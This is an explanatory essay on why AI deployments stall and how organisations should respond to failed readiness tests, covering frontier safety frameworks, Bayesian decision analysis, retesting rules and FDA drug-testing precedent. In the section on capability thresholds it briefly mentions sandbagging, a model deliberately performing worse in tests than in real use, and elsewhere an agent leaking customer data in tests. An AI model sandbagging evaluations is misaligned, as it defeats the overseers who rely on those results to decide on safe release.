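# Stalled AI Deployments and Failed Readiness Tests: When to Halt, Investigate or Proceed

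## Readiness tests and stalled AI deployments

A readiness test is an evaluation whose result should decide whether an AI system is put into use or used more widely. A hospital might count the tumours that a scan-reading program misses. A driverless-car firm might count crashes per million miles. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, check among other things whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. In each case, the organisation sets a readiness threshold in advance, which is the result the system must reach or stay below for deployment to go ahead.

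Many AI deployments stall, meaning that they stop moving towards release, whatever the cause. The system may have missed its threshold, or nobody may be able to show that it has met the threshold, perhaps because nobody ran the right test. The system may also be good enough but held up by something else, such as a permit or a budget line. From outside, all three cases look like a late product. An organisation that confuses them can spend a year retraining a model that only needed approval or, worse, seek approval for a model that doesn't work.

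The US Department of Defense has long used Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in real operations). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The levels also leave out data quality and the state of the human operators, who may trust the system too much or too little. Browne and Bailey would add five gates, including data readiness and human readiness, and require a minimum standard at each.

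### How organisations decide on a release

A release decision involves four jobs: setting the threshold, running the test, reviewing the result and deciding whether to release. In a small company, one manager may do all four in an afternoon.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates test results from the decision to release a model. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff work out how a model could cause such harm and which abilities it would need. They also choose "indicative thresholds", test scores that would suggest a model has those abilities. Before release, every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can find that the model has the dangerous abilities,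 find that it does not, or ask for slower and more detailed evidence, such as laboratory studies or experts trying to get dangerous help from the model. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision under the oversight of a board committee. A score over an indicative threshold is not decisive, because the panel also weighs how sound the test was. This discretion lets the panel discount a flawed test, but it could also let the panel discount a sound result that is inconvenient.

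Ordinary companies use simpler readiness tests. INFORMS's *AI That Actually Ships* (2026), an article from the American professional society for operations research, divides every project into prototype, pilot and production. To move up a stage, a team must show measured value with real users, approved access to the data, a rehearsed way to switch the system off and a named person who will own it after launch. For a customer-support assistant, the article suggests that the system should handle 20 to 40 per cent of questions without staff, with fewer than 5 per cent unsafe responses. These are one practitioner's targets and no study supports them, but a team that sets such targets before the pilot can at least tell whether it has failed.

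Some gates leave the first verdict to software. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes one for systems that look up documents before they answer. For each test case the software collects the results of a set of checks and applies four rules in order:

1. If no check produced a result, the case is "not evaluable".
2. If a failed check is one that the organisation has marked as blocking, or is on a fixed list of critical faults such as leaked personal data, the verdict is "block".
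3. If any other check has failed, apart from those the organisation only observes, the case goes to a human reviewer.
4. Otherwise the case passes.

The order matters. A case without results has no failed checks either, so without the first rule it would pass.

Averages can similarly hide serious failures. Suppose an AI agent scores 98, 97 and 97 on three measures but 40 on resisting attempts to make it give away customers' data. Its average is 83, so it passes a threshold of 80. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) therefore proposes "hard blocks", which rule out a positive verdict if there is a critical safety failure or missing mandatory evidence, whatever the average.

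None of this helps much if nobody knows whose decision it is. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that executives take responsibility for decisions about risk and that outsiders, or staff who did not build the system, take part in regular assessments. Companies can fall well short of this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), outside graders gave one company 13 per cent for decision-making. Its rules named no owner for any risk and no management risk committee. They included a procedure for go/no-go decisions but left unclear who would make them.

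The people in these jobs also want different things, and some of their interests give them a reason to keep a bad result quiet. Developers know the system best and usually want to release it. Testers want time and access, and an outside testing firm may also want its next contract. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the equivalent rules at the company that makes the Claude models, therefore excludes external reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and companies like it. A review group has less at stake in the launch than the developers do, though its members generally work for the same employer. Executives answer for revenue and for keeping up with rivals as well as for safety, and Anthropic concedes that its safety goals can conflict with its commercial priorities. Its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and inform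 the board afterwards, but the board must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Regulators answer to the public, which tends to blame them more for harm they let through than for benefits they delay. Patients, pupils and other road users may have the most to lose, and they seldom take part at all.

### Performance thresholds and capability thresholds

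A system fails a performance threshold by doing too badly. For example, a county might use a program to sort emergency calls in one district and want to extend it to the rest. It decides that the program may send at most 2 in every 1,000 urgent calls to the non-urgent queue. In a test on 1,000 recorded urgent calls, the program sends 9 there, so it fails. The obvious remedy is a better program.

Where to set such a threshold depends partly on values. Browne and Bailey give the example of a military AI with a 5 per cent error rate. A commander might accept that rate in a system that offers recommendations but not in one that controls a lethal weapon.

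A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules demand stronger safeguards before work or release continues, so a high score on a test of that ability is a warning. (A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a system, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, or securing it against theft.) Suppose a developer gives its new model 40 questions about laboratory problems a would-be poisoner would face, and its rules require stronger safeguards above 60 per cent. The last model scored 35 per cent and this one scores 78, so the release has to wait until those safeguards are in place. The developer does not need to make the model worse at chemistry if it can keep the dangerous part of the model's knowledge away from people who would misuse it. OpenAI notes that reducing risk generally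 does not require reducing capability.

Capability thresholds mainly concern frontier developers, which publish them in safety frameworks that specify which test results require which safeguards or halts. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company committed at the time to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. According to GovAI, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

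Low scores are also harder to trust for dangerous-capability thresholds than for performance thresholds. A developer facing a performance threshold has good reason to get the best results it can, so a low score probably reflects the system's real ability. On a dangerous-capability test, a low score suits the developer and can have causes other than inability. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or may have lacked tools that an attacker will have next year. The model may also perform worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do.

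Readiness tests also measure dangerous capabilities only indirectly. OpenAI's lower threshold for biology, which it calls High, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. No responsible tester will let novices attempt the whole process, so the evidence comes from substitutes such as questions about laboratory work. The result is often a "cannot rule out" finding, which means the tests neither show that the model has crossed the threshold nor exclude the possibility. Whether deployment then goes ahead depends on whether the developer requires proof of danger to halt or proof of safety to proceed.

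Both sorts of readiness test can produce false alarms, where a fit system fails, and misses, where an unfit system passes. Tightening a threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. How strongly a single failure indicates that a system is unfit depends on the rates of both errors and on the proportion of tested systems that are unfit.

### The possible responses

Once the result is in, an organisation has five responses open to it, some of which it can combine.

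- Proceed: release the system as planned.
- Conditional release: go ahead with limits on users, functions or settings, or with added safeguards. OpenAI planned this for its Astra model, as Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026), with a broad release but full hacking ability for only a small group of testers.
- Investigate: find out why the test came out as it did.
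- Halt: stop some or all use or development of the system until stated conditions hold.
- Abandon: end the deployment for good. NIST's *Manage*, a companion guide to its framework, reminds organisations that AI may simply be the wrong tool for the task.

Other schemes use more categories. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) has six states, from "deployable" to "blocked", including separate states for systems that need repair and systems that need more senior review. The finer labels help people who run many systems at once, but the phrase "stated conditions" in the definition of a halt probably matters more. Without stated conditions, a halt has no natural end, and the deployment can end up abandoned without anyone having decided to abandon it.

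An organisation can halt a deployment and investigate it at the same time, though people often argue as if it had to choose. Halting limits who is exposed to the system while the organisation finds out what is wrong. The county could withdraw its call-sorting program from the pilot district today and let engineers spend the next month on the nine misfiled calls. If it only halted the program, callers would be safe from it, but nobody would learn whether the fault was in the software or in the recordings. Investigating while the program kept running would leave callers in the pilot district at risk.

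The two choices also depend on different facts. Whether to halt depends on how much harm a misfiled call does, how likely one is, and how well human dispatchers manage without the program. If dispatchers misfile 15 urgent calls in 1,000, withdrawing the program from the district makes things worse. Whether to investigate depends on whether the engineers could find anything that would change what the county does.

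A halt can also be partial. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks, it paused only the internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and continued testing, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, requires developers to add protections and reassess the risks from the start whenever they find a model's risks unacceptable.

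### Where the cause of a stall can lie

The cause of a stall can lie in four places.

The system may be at fault because the program misfiles calls or the model is dangerous even with its current safeguards. The test may be at fault because its questions are too easy, its scoring is wrong, or it doesn't resemble real use closely enough. The organisation may be unready because it has no staff trained to act on the system's output or no one with the authority to approve it. There may also be an external obstacle, such as a permit that a regulator has not granted or a law that forbids sharing the necessary data.

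Most evaluations cover only the model, so causes inside the organisation are easy to overlook. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two systems in a large national school system that were technically promising but stalled. One estimates children's body measurements from ordinary photographs to identify pupils who may need a health check. The team had data and an early model within two months. Collecting data at more schools took over six more months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites and fit its visits into the school year. The system had reached about a dozen schools when the paper was written. The paper sorts such shortcomings into those that should block deployment altogether, those that should confine it to a pilot, and those that call only for closer monitoring.

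A stall can have causes in more than one place, and one may contribute to another. In that project, the photographs covered too narrow a range of schools, and slow approvals were part of the reason this weakness in the system took so long to fix.

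## What a stall or a failed test is evidence of

A fact helps identify the cause of a stall only if it is more likely under one cause than under the others. A missed launch date does not help, because a bad program, a bad test, an unprepared department or a missing permit would each cause one. Engineers' complaints that the test was unfair do not help either, because engineers also complain about fair tests.

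### Tracing a stall to its cause

The county's call-sorting program sent 9 of 1,000 urgent calls to the non-urgent queue, against a limit of 2. Bad luck in the choice of calls is an unlikely explanation, because a program that really misfiles 2 urgent calls in 1,000 would make 9 or more mistakes in such a test only about once in 4,000 tries. The likely explanations are a fault in the program or a fault in the test, and somebody has to listen to the nine calls to find out which. If most of them came over bad mobile lines, and the program also misfiles new calls of that kind, the program is at fault. If experienced dispatchers would have sent those callers to the non-urgent queue too, the answer key is probably wrong.

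Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, did the equivalent for AI agents that operate web pages and desktop software. They reviewed the records, including screenshots, of 150 attempts that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models judged all 150, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. In 122 cases the agent really had failed. In 16 it had done the task, but the automatic grader had rejected the result. In 7 the task was impossible; one, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The other 5 cases remained unclear. About 15 per cent of the failure scores were therefore wrong, but the share ran from none of 24 on one benchmark to 5 of 23 on two others, so no single correction would suit every benchmark. Because the sample contained only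 failures, it can't be used to estimate how many passes were wrong.

The share of flawed questions can be much higher among those that a strong system keeps getting wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming problems that one of its models could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent had serious flaws. OpenAI chose these problems because the model struggled with them, so the figure does not describe the whole benchmark. The most common flaw was a check that required one way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of research problems in physics, several answers by OpenAI's Astra looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions. As a system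 improves, it makes fewer real mistakes but the flawed questions stay in the test, so they account for a growing share of its failures. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a score of zero over many attempts as a sign of a broken task or grader before concluding that the system is incapable.

A test can also be at fault when the system passes, for example because the test covers far fewer cases a day than the deployment will. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an invented example of software that pays refunds. One payment in 100 is unsafe, and each unsafe payment loses $200. Without checks, the company would lose $219,000 a year at the pilot's 300 cases a day, which is within the $300,000 it will accept, but $1.2 million a year at the planned 1,644 cases a day. Reviewers would have to stop about 75 per cent of the unsafe payments to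 keep losses within that limit, but they can look at only 600 cases a day, which is enough to stop 31 per cent.

When the organisation is unready, the test results are often fine and the remaining work falls to people who do not work on the model. Legara and colleagues describe a second project, in the same school system as the photograph-based health checks, that analyses recordings of children reading aloud to identify those who may be falling behind. It grew out of a project the team had dropped because the data did not exist. The program reached a small pilot, and internal reviewers then set conditions for going further: limits on who could see a child's risk score, rules against stigmatising labels, somewhere to refer the children, consent procedures, and a plan for continuing through a change of leadership. They also asked for a comparison with the schools' existing screening, but most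 of the conditions had nothing to do with how well the program worked.

Legara and colleagues set out what the usual tools for evaluating models examine and what they miss:

| Condition | What the usual tools examine | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and daily work | The model's behaviour and intended use | Whether anyone can approve the rollout, and whether it fits staff routines and the school calendar |
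| Data | The dataset the team already has | Whether the institution can obtain, share, label and refresh data at full scale |
| Human oversight | Whether the design includes human review | Whether qualified reviewers exist and can overrule the system |
| Money | Nothing, as a rule | Whether funding lasts beyond the pilot |
| Law | Privacy of the model and its data | Whether this particular use has the consent and data-sharing permission it needs |

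The paper's evidence comes from two projects in one school system, and its conclusion that both stalled for institutional rather than technical reasons is slightly too simple. Nobody will know whether the photograph program works for children from a wider range of schools until someone tests it on them.

Other organisational causes are even harder to detect from a test score. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews research, journalism and industry reports on why organisations drop AI projects, and sorts the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from the people affected, development problems, organisational dynamics, lack of resources, and law. These include weak support from leaders, changed priorities, a lack of staff who can maintain the system, and computing costs. A team whose project has stopped for no clear reason could use the list to look for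 the cause.

An external obstacle is easiest to spot when the same system is deployed elsewhere. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. A model that performs well enough for release in the US probably performs well enough for the EU and UK too, so something other than performance generally explains the delay. Of the 68 delays and non-releases, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It attributes nine to other causes, including shortages of computing power, poor support for local languages and products that were not ready. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release, though the Act's rules for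 general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period.

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, European developers could build on the model as soon as American ones could, but the European public waited 71 days for the web app, so the model itself was not the obstacle. The UK has much the same data protection law as the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is because the EU enforces the law more aggressively and issues guidance more slowly. These explanations all rest on public sources, and a company that isn't ready has an incentive to blame the regulator. But if GovAI is right, most of the 56 releases would not have come sooner with more accurate models, though they might have with clearer guidance.

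### How much one failed test proves

Organisations often have to decide before they have any of this detail. Suppose the county knows only that its program failed and has to judge how likely the program is to be unfit.

Say that one in five of the programs that counties test is unfit, and that the test fails 80 per cent of unfit programs and 10 per cent of fit ones. Of 100 programs, 20 are unfit, and 16 of those fail. The other 80 are fit, and 8 of those fail as well. That makes 24 failures, of which 16 are unfit programs, so a program that fails has a 67 per cent chance of being unfit. Of the 76 programs that pass, 4 are unfit, or about 5 per cent. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

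P(unfit, given a fail) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.67

Although the test passes 90 per cent of fit programs, a third of the programs that fail it are fit, because fit programs far outnumber unfit ones. If only one program in 50 were unfit, a program that failed the test would have a 14 per cent chance of being unfit. If half were unfit, the chance would be 89 per cent.

### From a probability to a decision

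The county also needs to know what each mistake would cost. Put the cost of releasing an unfit program at 100, in whatever unit the county likes, and the cost of abandoning a fit one at 30. An investigation that settles the matter costs 5, and the county holds the program back until it is over. (Running the same test again until the program passes would not count as an investigation.) After the fail, the expected losses are:

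- Proceed: 0.67 × 100 = 67
- Abandon: 0.33 × 30 = 10
- Investigate: 5, since the county then releases the program only if it is fit

So the county should investigate, as it should whenever investigating would add less than 10 to its expected loss. This 10 is the value of information, which is the lowest expected loss from choosing now minus the expected loss from choosing after the answer is in. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it more generally as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if people used it optimally. Information that could not change the choice has no value in this sense.

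The failed test was useful. Before it, the expected loss was 20 from proceeding and 24 from abandoning, so the county would have gone ahead. After a pass, proceeding would still have an expected loss of 5.3, so a conclusive investigation, which adds a loss of 5, would be only slightly better than proceeding.

Real investigations are seldom conclusive, so Srivastava treats the value of perfect information as a ceiling on spending and asks for a separate estimate of what each experiment could reveal. A trial in which the refund software runs alongside the staff without paying anyone shows how often it errs, but not whether it saves money. The county's calculation also leaves out repairs. An investigation that shows how to fix an unfit program is worth more than one that only shows the program is unfit.

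### Which assumptions change the answer

Investigating is the best option in the county's case, but by a margin of only 5, and several ordinary changes would reverse the result. Each row below starts from the original figures after a failed test and assumes the county holds the program back while it investigates.

| Change | Proceed | Abandon | Investigate | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 10 | 5 | Investigate |
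| An unfit program costs 10,000 | 6,667 | 10 | 5 | Investigate |
| The investigation is right 90% of the time | 67 | 10 | 12.7 | Abandon |
| Both of these | 6,667 | 10 | 15 | Abandon |
| Waiting costs a further 6 | 67 | 10 | 11 | Abandon |
| Losing a fit program costs 300, and waiting forfeits 70% of that | 67 | 100 | 75 | Proceed |
| The decision-maker bears 5% of the harm | 3.3 | 10 | 5 | Proceed |
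| The decision-maker bears 10% of the loss from abandoning | 67 | 1 | 5 | Abandon |

Irreversible harm, represented here by a loss of 10,000, changes the right response to a pass but not to a fail, after which proceeding was already a bad idea. Releasing the system after a pass still carries about a 5 per cent chance of losing 10,000. That is an expected loss of 526, far more than the 28 the county would expect to lose by abandoning the program, so a pass is no longer enough for release.

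Irreversible harm also makes an imperfect investigation much less useful. Suppose the investigators correctly judge nine in ten fit programs and nine in ten unfit ones. If they clear a program that failed the test, there is still an 18 per cent chance that it is unfit. With the original costs, the county would release it, but the investigation saves only 2.3 and costs 5. With irreversible harm, the county would not release even a cleared program, so the investigation is worth nothing. It would be worth something only if the investigators wrongly cleared fewer than about 1 in 670 unfit programs. Other investigations may produce no answer. If the county learns either the truth or nothing, the investigation is worth 10 times its chance of success, so at a price of 5 it has to succeed more than half the time.

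Delay can favour either abandoning a program or releasing it. If keeping staff and contracts in place during the wait costs more than 5, the county does better to abandon the program than to investigate it. Delay favours release only where a system is very valuable and loses its value quickly. An example would be a program that helps hospitals through an epidemic, where abandoning a fit program would mean a loss of 300. Releasing it after a failed test would then be better than abandoning it, but investigating would still be best unless the wait used up more than about 60 per cent of the benefit.

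Organisations and regulators often overlook the downsides of delay. John Lidiard, who worked on GovAI's study of delays, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should consider delayed access to models when they design and apply AI rules. Anthropic raises another downside. According to GovAI's analysis of its safety framework, the company argues that a developer that slows down alone may let less responsible ones take the lead. This could be true, but Anthropic benefits from a high estimate of that risk.

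If a system is already in use, the operator must also decide whether to switch it off during the investigation. Suppose that an unfit program in the pilot district would do its 100 of harm evenly over a year and that the investigation takes a month. Leaving the program on adds 5.6 in expected harm. Switching it off avoids that harm but causes disruption, because the county must call dispatchers back at short notice. The county should switch the program off while it investigates if the disruption would do less than 5.6 of harm, and otherwise leave it on. If the program's harm would be irreversible, the figure rises to 556, and almost no disruption would justify leaving it on.

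The last change concerns who bears the losses. A company that bears only 5 per cent of the harm from an unfit program expects to lose 3.3 by releasing it, while callers and their families bear the other 63. The company can therefore calculate correctly and still release the program, and it will do so whenever its share of the harm is below 7.5 per cent. A regulator can err in the opposite direction. If it takes the full blame for harm but bears only a tenth of the loss when a fit program is abandoned, it loses 1 by abandoning the program and has no reason to spend 5 finding out whether the program was fit.

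### "Cannot rule out" findings and the burden of proof

Suppose instead that the county's test came back inconclusive, and that fit and unfit programs are equally likely to produce that result. The chance that the program is unfit stays at 20 per cent. If no further investigation is possible, the expected loss is 20 from proceeding and 24 from abandoning the program, so the county should proceed. If an unfit program would cause a loss of 10,000, the expected loss from proceeding is 2,000 and the county should stop.

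In general, release beats abandonment only when

P(unfit) < cost of abandoning a fit system / (cost of abandoning a fit system + cost of releasing an unfit one)

This limit is 30/130, or 23 per cent, with the original costs, and 0.3 per cent with irreversible harm. Disputes about the burden of proof are largely about how high the limit is. If it is high, release is the default when little is known, and anyone who wants a halt must find evidence of danger. If it is very low, the default is to halt unless the developer finds evidence of safety.

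Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, want the developer to bear the burden of proof, as in other dangerous industries. The designer of an American nuclear reactor must show that it would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that an AI developer might have to show that its activities keep the risk from AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000. They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Earlier flights had survived damage that the design did not allow for, and Feynman argued that their survival offered no assurance while nobody fully understood the damage. On this view, an unexplained warning is itself a danger. *Taking control* (2023) likewise objects to safety frameworks built around dangerous-capability tests, because they let development continue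 until a test demonstrates danger instead of requiring the developer to demonstrate safety.

There is also a good practical argument for this position. The developer has the model, the test records and the staff, so it can produce the missing evidence more easily than anyone else. If an inconclusive result counted as a pass, a developer could get its models released by testing them badly. Srivastava prevents this for ordinary companies with a third verdict, "insufficient", which keeps a system in its pilot until there is better evidence.

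The main objection to such a rule is that it halts harmless systems. In the county's example, four out of five programs with an inconclusive result are fit. The objection is stronger if the test rarely clears any system. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. If every new model gets the same result, the result does not distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

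Better evidence is scarce. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain in completing laboratory tasks. In that trial, 153 people with little experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025 without their safety filters, and half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

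Anyone who had halted those models because of the computer-based tests might therefore have acted on a false alarm, but the trial cannot establish that because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of its own and calls the results ambiguous, adding that such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the end.

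Legal scholars have had a similar argument about regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes John McGinnis, who thinks rules aimed at existential risk would obstruct a technology with extraordinary benefits and should wait until regulators know more. The reply is that international law already covers this situation, because under the Rio Declaration of 1992 scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. A measure can count as cost-effective without a full weighing of costs and benefits, provided it is the cheapest way to achieve its aim. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that cost-benefit analysis can itself favour precaution where AI is tied into other critical systems and a failure could spread from one to the next.

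The county's figures show a weakness in McGinnis's advice to wait. Waiting for knowledge is sensible if the system stays off the market in the meantime, but if it is already in use, the public bears the risk while regulators learn. Demanding proof that risk is below 1 in 100,000, however, is reasonable only to the extent that methods exist to prove it, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that frontier systems have few formal guarantees of safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a go/no-go decision requires the probability of each consequence under each action, and nobody has those probabilities after a "cannot rule out" finding.

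Much therefore depends on what a fail would lead to. In the earlier example, the inconclusive result left a 20 per cent chance that the system was unfit. Suppose a safeguard adds a loss of 3 but prevents 90 per cent of the harm. With the original losses, conditional release has an expected loss of 5, against 20 for unrestricted release and 24 for abandonment. Treating the result as a fail and adding the safeguard loses only 3 if the system is harmless. Anthropic has generally responded to uncertain biology results by adding safeguards. With irreversible harm, the same safeguard leaves an expected loss of 203, which is far worse than abandonment, so a developer facing harm on that scale needs much stronger protection before proceeding. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that making developers prove safety could also encourage them to release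 models in phases.

Severe consequences can discourage a company from acknowledging the result that triggers them. Anthropic's earlier rules would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause once a model reached a higher capability threshold. According to GovAI, the company came to see this as an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one.

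## Investigating a failed test without retesting until it passes

The county has decided to investigate its call-sorting program, which misfiled 9 of 1,000 urgent calls against a limit of 2. It could simply run the test again, but if the second run came out well, nobody would have much reason to look for the cause of the first. A sound investigation therefore leaves retesting until late:

1. Preserve the result. The county keeps the nine recordings, the program's output and the exact version of the program.
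2. Check the test for a wrong answer key, damaged recordings or a scoring mistake.
3. If the test was sound, look for the cause in the program, and find out whether other versions have the same fault.
4. Fix the cause, and not just the nine calls.
5. Retest on new calls, having settled beforehand how many runs there will be and what counts as a pass.
6. Record the original fail, the reasons for discounting any result, and who made the decision.

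Checking the test can bias the score. If staff look for mistakes only among the calls marked as failures, every correction raises the score. The county should also check a sample of the calls that the program apparently got right.

### How free retesting defeats a threshold

Suppose a program really misfiles 5.3 urgent calls in 1,000, well over the limit. In a test on 1,000 calls it will sometimes be lucky and make only two mistakes or fewer, which happens about 10 per cent of the time. If its developers may repeat the test on new calls and stop at the first pass, the chance that they get one within n runs is

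P(at least one pass) = 1 − (1 − 0.1)^n

That comes to 41 per cent for five runs, 65 per cent for ten and 88 per cent for twenty, even if nobody falsifies anything. Retesting also makes a pass weaker evidence that the program is fit. If one program in five is this bad and the rest misfile 1 call in 1,000, a program that passes its only run has about a 3 per cent chance of being unfit. If the developers had up to five tries, the chance is 9 per cent.

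The formula assumes the runs are independent. Replaying the same 1,000 calls through a deterministic program would produce the same fail five times. Unlimited retesting is most misleading when the test draws new cases each time or the system's answers vary by chance, as a language model's usually do.

The county could limit the damage in several ways, some better than others:

| Rule | Chance that the unfit program passes | Chance that a fit program passes |
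|---|---|---|
| One run, at most 2 errors | 10% | 92% |
| Up to five runs, first pass counts | 41% | over 99% |
| One retest only, first pass counts | 19% | 99% |
| Up to five runs, but at most 1 error to pass | 15% | over 99% |
| Five runs, all counted, at most 10 errors in total | under 0.1% | 99% |

Counting every run is by far the best rule, because each extra run then adds evidence. If the county's program made 9 errors in its first run and 1 in its second, its total would be 10 errors in 2,000 calls, still two and a half times the limit. The drawback is that somebody has to establish the right answer for 5,000 calls.

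After a genuine repair, the county can start counting test runs again, because results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. But each repair gives the developers another chance of a lucky pass, and five useless repairs bring the chance back to 41 per cent. So the county should also limit the number of repair-and-retest rounds, or require a better score in later ones. It needs fresh calls for each retest too, because engineers who have studied the nine misfiled calls can easily make the program handle those nine.

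### How drug makers investigate a failed test

Drug makers have had detailed rules for investigating failed tests for decades. They test samples of every batch before selling it, and US regulations require them to investigate any result outside the permitted range. They must do so even if they have already rejected the batch, because the cause may have affected other batches. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to investigate in its nonbinding guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022).

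Phase I takes place in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the prepared samples and tells a supervisor, who checks the method, raw data, calculations, instrument and reference solutions without assuming what went wrong. If they suspect a temporary instrument fault, they can run the same solution again. They may discard the failed result only if they can document a specific event that reasonably explains it, such as a spilled sample. A retest then replaces the original result, but the laboratory keeps the original data. The FDA expects laboratory errors to be rare, so a laboratory that keeps finding them has a problem with its training or equipment.

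If Phase I finds no clear laboratory error, the firm moves to Phase II, a full investigation led by the quality unit, the department that approves or rejects batches. Its staff review the production records, check whether the problem has occurred before and look for other batches that might share it. They may also order retests, preferably by a second analyst at least as experienced as the first. The firm must set the maximum number of retests in advance in a written procedure and may not change it based on the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the maximum number of retests, the firm must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

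FDA inspectors have found firms that repeated a test until it passed and then ignored the earlier failures. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance".

Averaging results can have much the same effect. Suppose a drug must contain between 90 and 110 per cent of the stated amount of its active ingredient. A first result of 89 and retests of 90 and 91 average 90, which is just within the range, yet the retests tend to confirm that the drug is weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but they are so scattered that the test may be unreliable. The FDA therefore wants the quality unit to judge the individual results.

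A quality unit can sometimes release a batch despite an unexplained failed test. In the FDA's example, the first test gives 89.5 and seven retests give results between 98.8 and 99.1. The laboratory check finds no error, the production records are normal, the product has a good history and the other tests of the batch agree with the retests. The quality unit might then release the batch, with all eight results on record. Some such allowance seems necessary because, according to the trade magazine BioPharm International, 5 per cent of tests could plausibly fall outside the limits even when the product is sound.

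### The Barr Laboratories judgment

In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc.* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey had to decide how much allowance to make. The government had sued Barr, an American drug maker, after FDA inspectors repeatedly criticised it for failings that included not investigating bad results.

The government argued that a batch with a single bad result had to be rejected unless the firm could show that the result was invalid. When Barr's laboratory check of a failed chemical test was inconclusive, two more analysts retested the sample, and Barr released the batch if both retests and the average of all three results were within the limits.

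Judge Alfred Wolin rejected both positions. He thought it extreme to condemn a batch because one tablet in a million failed, and he left room for scientific judgment. But Barr's rule would have released a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91, one fail just below the limit and two passes just above it. He held that a firm must investigate before it retests and that its procedure must include a point at which testing stops. He did not set one number of retests for every case. Drawing on an inspector's testimony, he noted that three passes out of four, or five out of six, could not overcome an unexplained fail, but that seven out of eight possibly could. The FDA's example of seven good retests after one bad result is also seven out of eight.

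In one of the batches, aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets tested contained 64.8 per cent of the intended codeine, below the 75 per cent minimum for any tablet. Barr tested fifty more, found them all acceptable and released the batch, but Wolin ordered a recall. The test is meant to detect differences between tablets, so fifty good tablets do not show that the low result was an error. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that gives away a customer's data in one of its first ten test conversations and behaves well in the next fifty.

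Wolin ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had shown that its processes made them reliably, but he let the company stay open because it had already improved a good deal. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, the case ended with a consent order that required Barr to report every out-of-specification result to the FDA unless it had clearly documented a laboratory error.

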